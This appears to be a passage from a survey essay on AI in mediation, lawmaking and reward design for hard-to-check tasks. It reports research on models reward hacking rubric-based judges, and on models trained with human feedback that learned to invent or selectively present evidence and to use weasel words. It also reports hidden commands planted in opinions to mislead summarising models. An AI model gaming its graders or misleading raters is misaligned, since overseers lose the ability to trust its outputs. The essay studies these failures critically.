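Tessler and colleagues consider whether agreement is even desirable, and say that a group statement need not express a single view. It can record where people differ, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. In two thirds of the discussions, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, which suggests that they weren't endorsing it just to be polite. But people reported no change in their views in about 60% of the discussions, so many of them may have liked the statement as a better-written version of what they already thought.

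Endorsing a statement also doesn't commit anyone to act on it. A participant could agree that the government should raise the minimum wage without having to pay higher wages. In the 2026 assessment, the researchers reply that the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise, refine and accept or reject, not binding policies. That is a reasonable account of the machine's purpose, but it means the ratings come from people with little to lose. The researchers ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, and leave the question open.

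Mediators also often try to build trust between the two sides, which the Habermas Machine can't do while it keeps them apart. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who meet in person can read nonverbal cues and get to know each other. But keeping people apart may make it easier for them to say what they really think.

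### Consensus and compromise

The Habermas Machine looks for statements that people already agree with or can come to accept, which is closer to consensus than to compromise. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a family deciding on dinner. One person wants chicken, another beef and another lamb. They all agree that dinner should include meat, but that consensus doesn't settle what to cook. They would reach a compromise by agreeing to eat chicken tonight, because it is already in the refrigerator, and beef and lamb another time.

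In a compromise, some people give something up in return for an outcome that is better for everyone than having no deal. It is like a negotiated deal, except that there may be no prices or payoffs to score.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried to produce compromises using 2,400 pairs of opposing views about public places. In each pair, one person found a place safe or welcoming and another didn't, and both suggested improvements. In one example, the first person valued the close ties between neighbours, while the second worried about drug use in a park after dark. One proposed compromise was for pairs of volunteers to host evening activities in the park. The researchers preferred this to a proposal for lights and security cameras, which didn't support the first person's sense of community.

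Their signal came from a model that scores how similar two texts are in emotional content and point of view. It compared each proposed compromise with each of the two views, and the compromise counted as neutral if the two scores were close. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the proposals and used the scores to revise them.

The researchers also had Claude score its own proposals. The scores rose as Claude revised the proposals, but the proposals hardly improved. Feedback from the separate model worked better. When the researchers picked the most neutral proposals from four methods, between 46% and 50% came from the method that used this feedback, and less than 1% came from a single plain instruction.

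That comparison is somewhat circular, because the model that provided the feedback also measured neutrality. A study with 50 people is better evidence, and this method produced the most acceptable compromises there too. The researchers then used the results to train two smaller models that no longer needed the similarity scores.

Neutrality is a strange target for a compromise, though, because a proposal can be neutral by being irrelevant to both views. A proposal that scores 0.1 for similarity to each view has a difference of zero, while one that scores 0.8 and 0.6 has a difference of 0.2. The instructions reduced this risk by making the model identify both people's suggestions before writing. But even when a proposal is relevant, the scores don't measure how much each person is giving up. A proposal equally similar to both views may not be fair if one person is asking for a safe walk home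 and the other would just prefer fewer cameras.

### Models standing in for the participants

Collecting people's approval takes time and money. Bakker and colleagues spent about £46,000 on their study, paying people £15 an hour on average. A model that could predict the participants' reactions could provide a lot of feedback much more cheaply.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to read a person's opinion and a group's draft statement, then write the critique that person would write. They used data from 1,662 Habermas Machine discussions with 2,290 people, and tested the models on people and questions that weren't in the training data.

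They argue that a good stand-in doesn't have to use the same words as the person, as long as the outcome is just as good for everyone. To test this, they gave the Habermas Machine the simulated critiques and compared its revised statements with those it had written from the real critiques. Predicted approval fell significantly when the critiques came from models with no special training, but fell little or not at all when they came from the trained models, even when those models replaced everyone in the group.

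A reward model predicted these approval scores, and no people rated the new statements. One published example suggests that the scores can miss a lot. A participant supported some kind of wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model, with 30 billion parameters, raised the same objection. The smaller one, with 1 billion, wrote that it agreed with the statement and that the statement captured the nuances well. Predicted approval held up for both models, so it may not be a very sensitive test of whether a stand-in passes on someone's objections.

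In the same experiment, replacing one person's critique made little difference to the Habermas Machine's revised statement, whichever model wrote the replacement. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the machine tends to disregard critiques that are very different from the rest. The minority's average weight can still rise after the critiques if the machine responds to two dissenters in a group of five but often ignores a lone one. Ignoring lone dissenters would be a serious weakness, because they are the people a majority rule protects least.

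If developers trained a mediator on simulated people, one model would write the statements, another would object to them and a third would score the result. A mistake about what some kinds of people want could then go through the whole process without any of those people seeing it. Jarrett and colleagues say they intend their models for simulation, not as substitutes for people, and that real people must evaluate the results.

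### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Most of this research used volunteers who had no personal quarrel with each other. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) is an exception. It describes a project that Konya, Thorburn and colleagues ran with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 peacebuilders took part, including Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

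Each of these three groups held its own dialogue, and then all three held a joint one. People answered questions anonymously and voted on some of each other's answers, and software estimated how they would have voted on the rest. The organisers expected unequal numbers from each side, so they ranked each answer by its support in the group that liked it least, rather than by its total support. An answer with 95% support in one group and 40% in another would score 40%, even if the first group were ten times larger.

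This applies the lowest-rating rule to groups instead of individuals. It can be too strict when there are many groups, because one wrong estimate, such as for a single age group, could make an otherwise popular answer lose. The organisers therefore also used a method from Community Notes, the system on the social network X that lets users add context to posts. The method separates an answer's general appeal from the extra support it gets from people who lean the same way, and favours answers with high general appeal and little of that extra support.

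Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then combined the best answers into polished statements, keeping people's own words where possible. Human experts reviewed the statements before the participants held a final vote. The process produced five statements addressed to world leaders and five to people in the region, and each had the support of at least 84% of participants on each side.

This is impressive given the circumstances, and the support comes from real votes by people with a stake in the conflict. But Konya and colleagues call their work a case study rather than research. They had few opportunities for controlled experiments, so it isn't clear how much the AI added beyond what good human facilitators would have achieved. The participants had already chosen to work for peace, so their agreement is weak evidence of what most Israelis and Palestinians would accept. The world leaders who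 received the joint demands also had no obligation to act on them.

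## Lawmaking: drafting rules whose effects come late

A law, unlike a mediator's statement, binds people whether or not they agreed to it, so mistakes in lawmaking are serious. They are also unusually hard to identify. Suppose a parliament caps rents and rejects a bill to subsidise new housing. By the time the cap has affected how many homes builders put up, interest rates and migration will have affected that number too, and nobody will ever see what the subsidy would have done. Even someone with perfect data on both policies would have to decide how much one tenant's lower rent matters compared with another family's failure to find a flat.

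The forum post *Is it time to start training AI in governance and policy-making?* says the field has "no compiler or unit tests".

### Learning from what passed

Legislatures produce plenty of records to train on. Members of the US Congress introduced 20,253 bills in the two-year term that began in 2019, and we know which ones became law. Nay and Daily (2022) argue in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy* that AI systems could learn human values from such records, because democratic policy-making combines citizens' preferences about a huge range of situations.

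As a first step, they built a system that predicts which bills matter to each US public company, whether a bill would help or harm the company, how significant it is and how likely it is to pass. They trained the system on more than a million labels and report that it predicts significance and passage accurately. They checked its predictions about companies against the stock market. If investors come to expect one party to win an election, shares in the companies its bills would help should rise relative to shares in those they would harm.

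This is a sensible way to test whether a system can tell how a bill would affect a company. But share prices reflect expected profits, so a bill that lets a factory pollute a river may look good by this measure. The label for passage records only whether a bill got enough votes, so a model trained to write bills that are likely to pass could learn to bury an unpopular clause or add a small subsidy for every wavering legislator's district.

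Nay and Daily acknowledge that policy-making is imperfect and that many human values never make it into law. Existing statutes are still a good guide for a system that has to follow the law, but a much worse one for a system that drafts new laws, because people usually want a new law when they think the existing ones are wrong.

### A redistribution rule designed to win votes

Researchers can avoid the long wait for results by testing a rule in a small invented society, where it takes effect within minutes. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) did this with a four-player game. In each round, every player receives some coins and chooses how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. One player always receives 10 coins, and in the most unequal version the other three receive 2 each.

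Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of her coins and the others contribute everything. The fund then grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows how three traditional rules would divide it.

| Rule | Basis for payment | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

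When real people played, contributions under equal shares fell over time, because players could keep their own coins and still receive a share of everyone else's. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved the inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more but the richer player didn't, which is understandable if she gets back 2.5 coins for every 5 she puts in.

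The researchers wanted an AI system to find a rule that people would prefer to all three. They first trained neural networks to imitate how real people play and vote. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust a new rule until it won as many votes as possible from these virtual players. Next, they tested the rule on new groups of people, added the results to the training data and repeated the process.

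In the tests, people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for final rounds played for real money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% against libertarianism and 54.5% against liberal egalitarianism. In the most unequal groups, it got 47.4% against liberal egalitarianism, which wasn't reliably different from a tie.

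Koster and colleagues also trained 61 experienced players to divide the fund as referees, paying them £2 for each vote they won. When new players tried both the human referees and the AI's rule, 63.3% preferred the AI's rule. The human referees had tended to give too little to poorer players who contributed a large share of what they had.

The AI's rule was simple enough for the researchers to plot on a chart. It paid people mainly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. The system arrived at this combination of help for poorer players and penalties for freeloaders without being told to.

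It mattered that the virtual players imitated real people. The researchers trained a second rule on virtual players who only maximised their own earnings, and it heavily favoured the three poorer players, who outnumber the richer one in a vote. When real people played under this rule, the richer players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share, and 57.2% of people preferred the original rule.

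Democratic AI gets a good signal because the game removes most of what makes lawmaking difficult. Every voter played under both rules before choosing between them, whereas a real electorate never experiences a bill its parliament rejected. The effects also appeared within half an hour, and players could only keep or contribute coins.

The objective is still open to dispute. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that maximising votes can let a majority mistreat a minority, and suggest adding protections to the objective. But someone would have to choose those protections, and one reason for using votes was to spare researchers from choosing the goal. They also say their results don't support an "AI government" and that elected people should decide which policies to implement.

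### Taxes for simulated workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) involves no people in the training. It simulates an economy in which workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. An AI planner sets the income tax rates each year and shares the revenue equally among the workers. Both the workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning.

A worker with *C* coins who has done an amount of labour *L* has a utility of

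*u* = (*C*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − *L*,

where η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value to someone who already has many. Each worker tries to increase its own utility, while the planner tries to increase a measure of social welfare. The researchers tried two such measures. One is an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with low incomes, and the other is equality multiplied by productivity.

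Training is unstable because the workers adapt to taxes that keep changing in response to them. The researchers therefore phased in the penalty for working, exposed the workers to a wide range of random taxes, and only then let the planner start optimising.

They first tried the method in an economy where each worker makes a single decision, because the economist Emmanuel Saez had already worked out the best taxes for that case. The planner arrived at nearly the same taxes. In the larger economy, which runs for ten tax years, the planner did better than Saez's formula. With four workers, the weighted average of utilities was over 8% higher, and equality times productivity was over 12% higher. With ten workers, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%.

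Saez's formula falls short here because it assumes that one worker's choices don't affect another's. In the simulation, higher taxes on the most skilled builder led it to buy less wood and stone, so the poorest workers, who sold these materials, earned less even though the higher taxes didn't apply to them.

The workers also learned, without any instructions, to avoid tax by varying their income from year to year. In the four-worker economy, the planner charged its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and much lower rates between 160 and 510. A worker that earns 160 coins in each of two years has 242 coins taxed at the high rates. If it earns 310 in one year and 10 in the next, its total income is the same, but only 121 coins are taxed at those rates. The planner still did better than the traditional taxes. This is encouraging because anticipating how people will get around a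 rule is a large part of good drafting.

However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's advantage depends on nobody responding in ways the model leaves out. These workers can't emigrate, for example, or vote the planner out.

The survey also notes that the ranking of taxes depends on the choice of welfare measure. Suppose one tax gives an output of 1,000 and an equality score of 0.5 out of 1, while another gives 800 and 0.6. If welfare is measured as equality times output, the first tax is better, by 500 to 480. Squaring the equality score, to give it more weight, would make the second better, by 288 to 250. In Zheng and colleagues' own results, Saez's taxes always beat a simplified version of the US federal schedule on one welfare measure and often lost to it on another.

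Zheng and colleagues said their results were not ready for use as real policy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), came with a similar warning.

### Agents in place of lawmakers and voters

More recent projects use language models to simulate the people who make decisions, rather than the effects of those decisions. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built agents to represent 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. A language model sorted each lawmaker's speeches and votes from 2003 to 2023 into a record of the policies they had supported or opposed, and the agent could consult this record.

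The agents then considered 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Each agent wrote a statement of its lawmaker's position, which had to match the lawmaker's actual vote. A mediator model based on the Habermas Machine wrote four drafts of a common statement for the party. Each agent explained what a draft had left out or distorted and gave a one-sentence verdict, which software converted into a rating from 1 to 5. The draft with the highest average rating won each of the five rounds, and the agents' comments guided the next round. The ratings were used only to select drafts, not to retrain the mediator.

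To evaluate the statements, Gudiño-Rosero grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records. A statement covered a faction if the faction's agents gave it an average rating of at least 3.75. The table shows how often the mediator's statements covered significantly more factions than the party's press release did. In the last column, the ratings came from a model that had read the lawmakers' speeches on the proposal instead of their earlier records.

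| Party | Mediator ahead, using earlier records | Mediator ahead, using speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 proposals | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

The mediator did well for most parties, but no lawmaker rated any of the statements. The agents' ratings of press releases correlated at 0.68 with the speech-based ratings for the Social Democrats, but at only 0.25 for the Centre and 0.22 for the People's Party. The result for the Liberals also fell from 9 of 10 to 3 of 7 when the source of the ratings changed. A mediator trained on these agents might therefore learn to please simulated politicians who have little in common with the real ones.

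Press releases are also a weak baseline, because parties write them to persuade voters and look united. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges this and adds that a statement can include every faction's concerns while hiding from voters that the factions disagree.

In a class at Stanford's business school, 30 undergraduates tried to build agents that voted as they would. According to *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the students first voted on ten shareholder proposals, questions that a company's investors decide. They didn't know that these votes would later serve as a test. Each student then discussed their views with Claude, and the student's agent consulted a record of the answers when it voted.

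On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Two agents matched all ten votes. One of their students had asked Claude for the questions it thought she would find hardest, and the other had asked it to argue with him.

Another student asked his agent what it had assumed about him. It answered that he wanted companies to be transparent but didn't want to restrict them. He had never said this, but he recognised it as exactly right, so the agent had put his tacit view into words. The class also found that people often didn't know what they thought, and at times it felt as though Claude was doing the thinking for them. If an agent helps to form the view that it later represents, a high score for matching that view is weak evidence that it represents the person well.

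The following week, the agents met in a model legislature to vote on three divisive shareholder proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy other agents' votes, and the software enforced the deals. The students could watch but not intervene. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens buying votes on the other two. The teacher says this could have been a fluke.

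Many of the other agents did badly. One voted against its student on every proposal and gave no clear reason. Another changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. Agents often bribed others that were already going to vote their way.

The teacher concluded that an agent needs to know how strongly the person it represents feels about each issue, what they would trade away and where they would refuse to compromise. Almost none of the agents had this information. The tokens were also a poor incentive because they weren't worth anything, while a real legislator has a career and constituents to think about. In an earlier experiment by the teacher, agents wrote a constitution that grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000 in twelve sessions, and they spent most of their debates on procedure.

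Better agents might fix many of these failures. But the Swiss and Stanford projects measured how well the agents represented people, not whether the proposals were good.

### Governments that draft with AI

Governments have started to use AI for lawmaking without waiting for a better signal. In April 2025, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the office will connect the country's laws to court rulings and public services in one database, and AI will regularly suggest updates. The announcement said the system would speed up lawmaking by up to 70%, but gave no basis for that figure.

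The following month, officials presented the plan to more than 120 government leaders. *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet, 2025) describes software that would simulate a law's impact before it takes effect and measure it in real time afterwards. Human legislators would still approve and issue every law. These were plans, and neither announcement reported an evaluation of AI-written drafts. Measuring impact would help, but data collected after a law passes doesn't show what would have happened without it.

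ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the previous month, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He asked it for a proposed rule on a topic the audience had suggested. One employee said the result looked like the usual public notice but lacked the text of the regulation.

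The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ," he said, according to meeting notes. "We want good enough." An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. ProPublica's report doesn't mention any evaluation of that draft. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

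Both governments emphasised speed, which is easy to measure. Faster drafting is useful if the laws are just as good, but nobody involved has published evidence that they are.

### What a reviewer can check

Some questions about a draft have right answers, such as whether the laws it cites exist. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the lawyer Jordan Ascher proposes that agencies not use a model's output if checking it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves.

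In Ascher's example, a model concludes that a proposed rule is lawful. A government lawyer can read one court decision and judge whether the rule is consistent with it. Confirming that the rule is consistent with every relevant decision is much harder, because she would have to look for cases the model missed. AI assistants could split the job into one question per case, but someone would still have to make sure the list of cases was complete.

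Summaries of public comments are a borderline case. US agencies must respond to significant comments, which can number in the thousands, and a court may strike down a rule if the agency doesn't. Fully checking a summary means reading all the comments again. Ascher suggests testing a model on comments from past rules, where staff have already written their own analysis, or checking its summary against a sample of comments that staff consider important.

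Such tests could miss deliberate manipulation. In another part of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero added hidden commands and false statistics to people's opinions before language models summarised them. The models were especially easy to mislead when opinion was almost evenly divided. Detection software and extra training reduced the problem substantially, though attackers may adapt as detectors improve. Anyone with an interest in a regulation could try the same kind of manipulation in a public comment.

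How people will respond to a law is harder to check. Simulated workers found a way to avoid the AI Economist's taxes, and the model that Liu, Mou and colleagues trained on old regulations rediscovered many of the loopholes in them. Legislators could use similar systems to search a draft for loopholes before they vote on it. A lawyer can usually confirm a loophole once it's pointed out, but a failed search doesn't prove that there are none. Real people also have options that the simulation leaves out.

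Testing a law's text can't settle what the law should aim at. Zerzan's "good enough" depends on how much cost is acceptable for a given gain in safety, and passengers and airlines may disagree about that. Officials can use a model to list the options and the arguments for each. But Ascher warns that models tend to produce the answers users want, so an official who already favours one option may get a persuasive case for it. He recommends asking for the strongest objections first, and showing reviewers the instructions used to produce each draft.

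Legitimacy depends on how a law came about as well as on its content. People may accept a law they dislike if their representatives considered the objections and can lose office over the result. An AI system could produce the same text without any of that happening. Requiring a human to approve each law helps only if that person has time to examine it, so Ascher argues that agencies should generate no more text than their staff can properly review. The Department of Transportation has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since Trump returned to office.

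## Model judges, rubrics and transfer from checkable tasks

An agency that struggles to review the drafts it already has can't score the thousands more that reinforcement learning would need. Developers can get around this in two ways, though neither makes the human overseer a better judge. They can write a rubric and have a second model score each draft against it, or they can train a model on mathematics, code and other tasks that a program can check, and hope that the skill carries over to drafting.

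### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. A stronger model wrote a rubric for each question by reading the question and a reference answer, then listing 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

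One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. It is essential that an answer use the right formula and recommend about 150 milliequivalents. It is important, but not essential, that it explain why doctors only partly correct the acidity at first.

The model in training writes 16 answers to each question, and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decides which criteria each answer meets. If criterion *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

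*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ.

Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, as it does with forecasts. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This version worked better overall than the fixed weights.

The researchers tested the medical model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's ratings without a rubric. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the model may have partly learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. On multiple-choice science questions, where scores mostly don't depend on a judge, the gain was up to 7%.

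A smaller experiment compared different sources for the rubric.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

This partly answers the worry that an expert can't write a rubric for a skill she can't explain. She can supply a good example, and a model can work out criteria from it. But medicine already has textbooks full of explicit standards, so it is an easier case than negotiation. Models may also be worse at listing mistakes to avoid. In one test, removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest the model wrote poor ones, because anticipating mistakes often takes human intuition and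 expertise.

### A rubric for a settlement

Suppose a bakery refuses to pay for flour it says arrived damp, and the supplier blames the bakery's storeroom. A model drafts a settlement, and a judge scores it using the weights above.

| Criterion | Weight | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| States who pays how much, and by when | 1.0 | Whether either side could have got better terms |
| Deals with every claim that either side raised | 1.0 | Whether someone raised a claim only to trade it away |
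| Gives each side something it asked for | 0.7 | How much each side wanted it |
| Says what happens if another delivery arrives damp | 0.7 | Whether the two sides trust each other enough to follow the procedure |
| Acknowledges the trouble caused to the bakery | 0.3 | Whether the baker will believe it |
| Avoids vague terms such as "reasonable care" | 0.9 | Whether insisting on precision would have ended the talks |

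A draft that meets only the first four criteria scores 3.4/4.6, or 0.74. Adding a stock sentence of regret raises the score to 0.80, even if the baker finds it insulting.

Completeness and clarity work as written criteria because a judge can check them by reading the text. Most of the items in the right-hand column depend on facts outside the text, such as what each side privately wanted. Researchers could supply some of these facts by inventing the dispute and telling the judge both sides' limits, as they do in negotiation games. In a real dispute, someone would have to find them out.

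The last row is harder. A good mediator sometimes leaves a term vague on purpose because she senses that neither side will sign if she spells it out. The criterion against vagueness is usually right, but she may not be able to say when to ignore it. A rubric for this dispute could leave the criterion out, but only if its writer already shared her sense of the situation. Her finished settlement would not show a model whether the vague phrase was deliberate or careless.

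### Satisfying the list

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a model trains hard against rubrics like these. Every 25 training steps, they checked how many of the criteria that the judge had just begun to count as met were unanimously judged unmet by a panel of three stronger models.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credit that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

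Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer implied but never stated, or gave credit for statements that were only on roughly the right topic. A careless judge might make the first of these mistakes on the settlement rubric's first criterion, by accepting an amount with no payment date.

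Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. A small difference suggests the model has absorbed what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, about when the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's own scores kept rising.

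Using a stronger judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the panel used the rubrics to compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge to its original version, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had improved by 1.07 for completeness but fallen by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

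The researchers' explanation is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead someone. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers haven't tested it by changing the weights. They also ran each setup only once, and people didn't make the final comparisons.

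Other researchers have proposed defences. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to learn one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) is meant to repair defects in the rubric before training starts. These methods could make a rubric harder to game, but someone still has to recognise a missing quality before adding it to the rubric.

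### When people give the approval

People can respond to qualities that nobody put in a rubric, but they can also be fooled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes this worse. A model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. People with access to the story then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

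Training raised people's approval rate for the answers by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In one version, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The model had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly. On programming tasks, approval rose by about 14 points while correctness barely changed.

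*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later found serious problems with the setup behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

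When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they brought back the missing-text problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three original setups and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that people would no longer be misled. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

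In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because people with limited time can't check long documents either. That doesn't make the result good evidence about ordinary training, especially since the original paper didn't mention the restriction. But someone judging a law or a settlement also has to do so without all the relevant information. Chandna and colleagues could fix the reward signal by supplying the story, but nobody can supply the equivalent for a law whose effects are decades away.

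Other evidence suggests that a model's responses can become less honest as their ratings rise. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one of the paper's tests, the same training substantially increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

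The raters may also have no settled view for a model to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an opinion when asked for one, particularly about values. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the data changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model trained on the full data would have learned the opposite verdict in those cases. The inconsistency was also biased in one direction, so collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

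### The case for transfer

If the signals for fuzzy tasks are this unreliable, it may be better to train on checkable tasks and rely on transfer. Bowkis and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who discussed it on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. In their summary, continued reinforcement learning on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks will produce skills that generalise to other areas, including those where work is hard to check.

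There are some reasons to believe this. Many useful habits, such as trying another approach when one fails, aren't specific to mathematics or code. Training OpenForecaster on short-range questions made its long-range forecasts more consistent. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer did well against sellers it had not encountered before. But both results show transfer between fairly similar tasks, from one kind of forecast to another and from one kind of haggling to another.

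Transfer to less similar tasks can go wrong. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents trained in one simulated environment, both in that environment and in others. Confirmation bias accounted for more than 10% of the errors in every scenario, which the researchers take as a sign that trained agents become overconfident and stop checking their work. This habit would be dangerous in a negotiator or legislator, though it may do little harm where a program catches every mistake.

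Developers can combine checkable rewards with rubrics. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one team used checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and this worked better than either alone. Rubrics can also help in mathematics, by penalising bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### Weak teachers and strong students

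Transfer may also let a capable model learn from a poor overseer. Researchers at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of a human overseer. The small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels. They had the correct answers, so they could check whether the larger model merely copied the small model's mistakes.

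The students usually did better than their teachers. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 when an extra training term rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even if the teacher disagreed. The results were much weaker at predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, a task closer to the fuzzy ones that matter here.

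The researchers suggest this happens because a strong model may already understand the task from its earlier training, so even flawed labels can be enough to indicate which task it should do. The search for mutually predictable labels relies on the same idea but uses no teacher.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for predictions of numerical quantities and under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 0.10 on the same measure, the student's error is at most 0.20. When those assumptions don't hold, the student can disagree with the teacher because the student is wrong.

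The paper also finds that the teacher must generalise well and have well-calibrated confidence, and that a student trained for too long will learn the teacher's mistakes. This is discouraging for hard-to-supervise tasks. A student can avoid learning a teacher's random errors, but if every teacher rates confident-sounding laws above cautious ones, the student can learn that preference as easily as anything else.

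### Why success is hard to confirm

Bowkis and colleagues disagree that language models' skill at writing is a good example of transfer to a fuzzy task. Writing has no answer key, but they classify it as easy to supervise because people can give reliable feedback on it even if they can't define good prose. Models probably learned to write well from that feedback, or from criticising their own work, and not from practice at mathematics. If so, their skill is evidence that models can learn fuzzy tasks when people judge them well, but little evidence about tasks that people judge badly.

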